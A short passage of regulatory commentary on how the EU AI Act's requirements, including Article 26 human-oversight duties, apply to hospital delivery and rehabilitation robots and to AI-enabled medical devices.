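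Many delivery robots are likely to count as machinery. The regulation removes machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and requires the European Commission to add similar ones to the machinery rules by the same date. The requirements to be carried over don't include Article 26. A hospital could therefore be legally required to assign a competent overseer to a rehabilitation robot but not to one that delivers medicines.

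The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), the Commission has proposed making the medical device regulations, rather than the AI Act, the main framework for these products.
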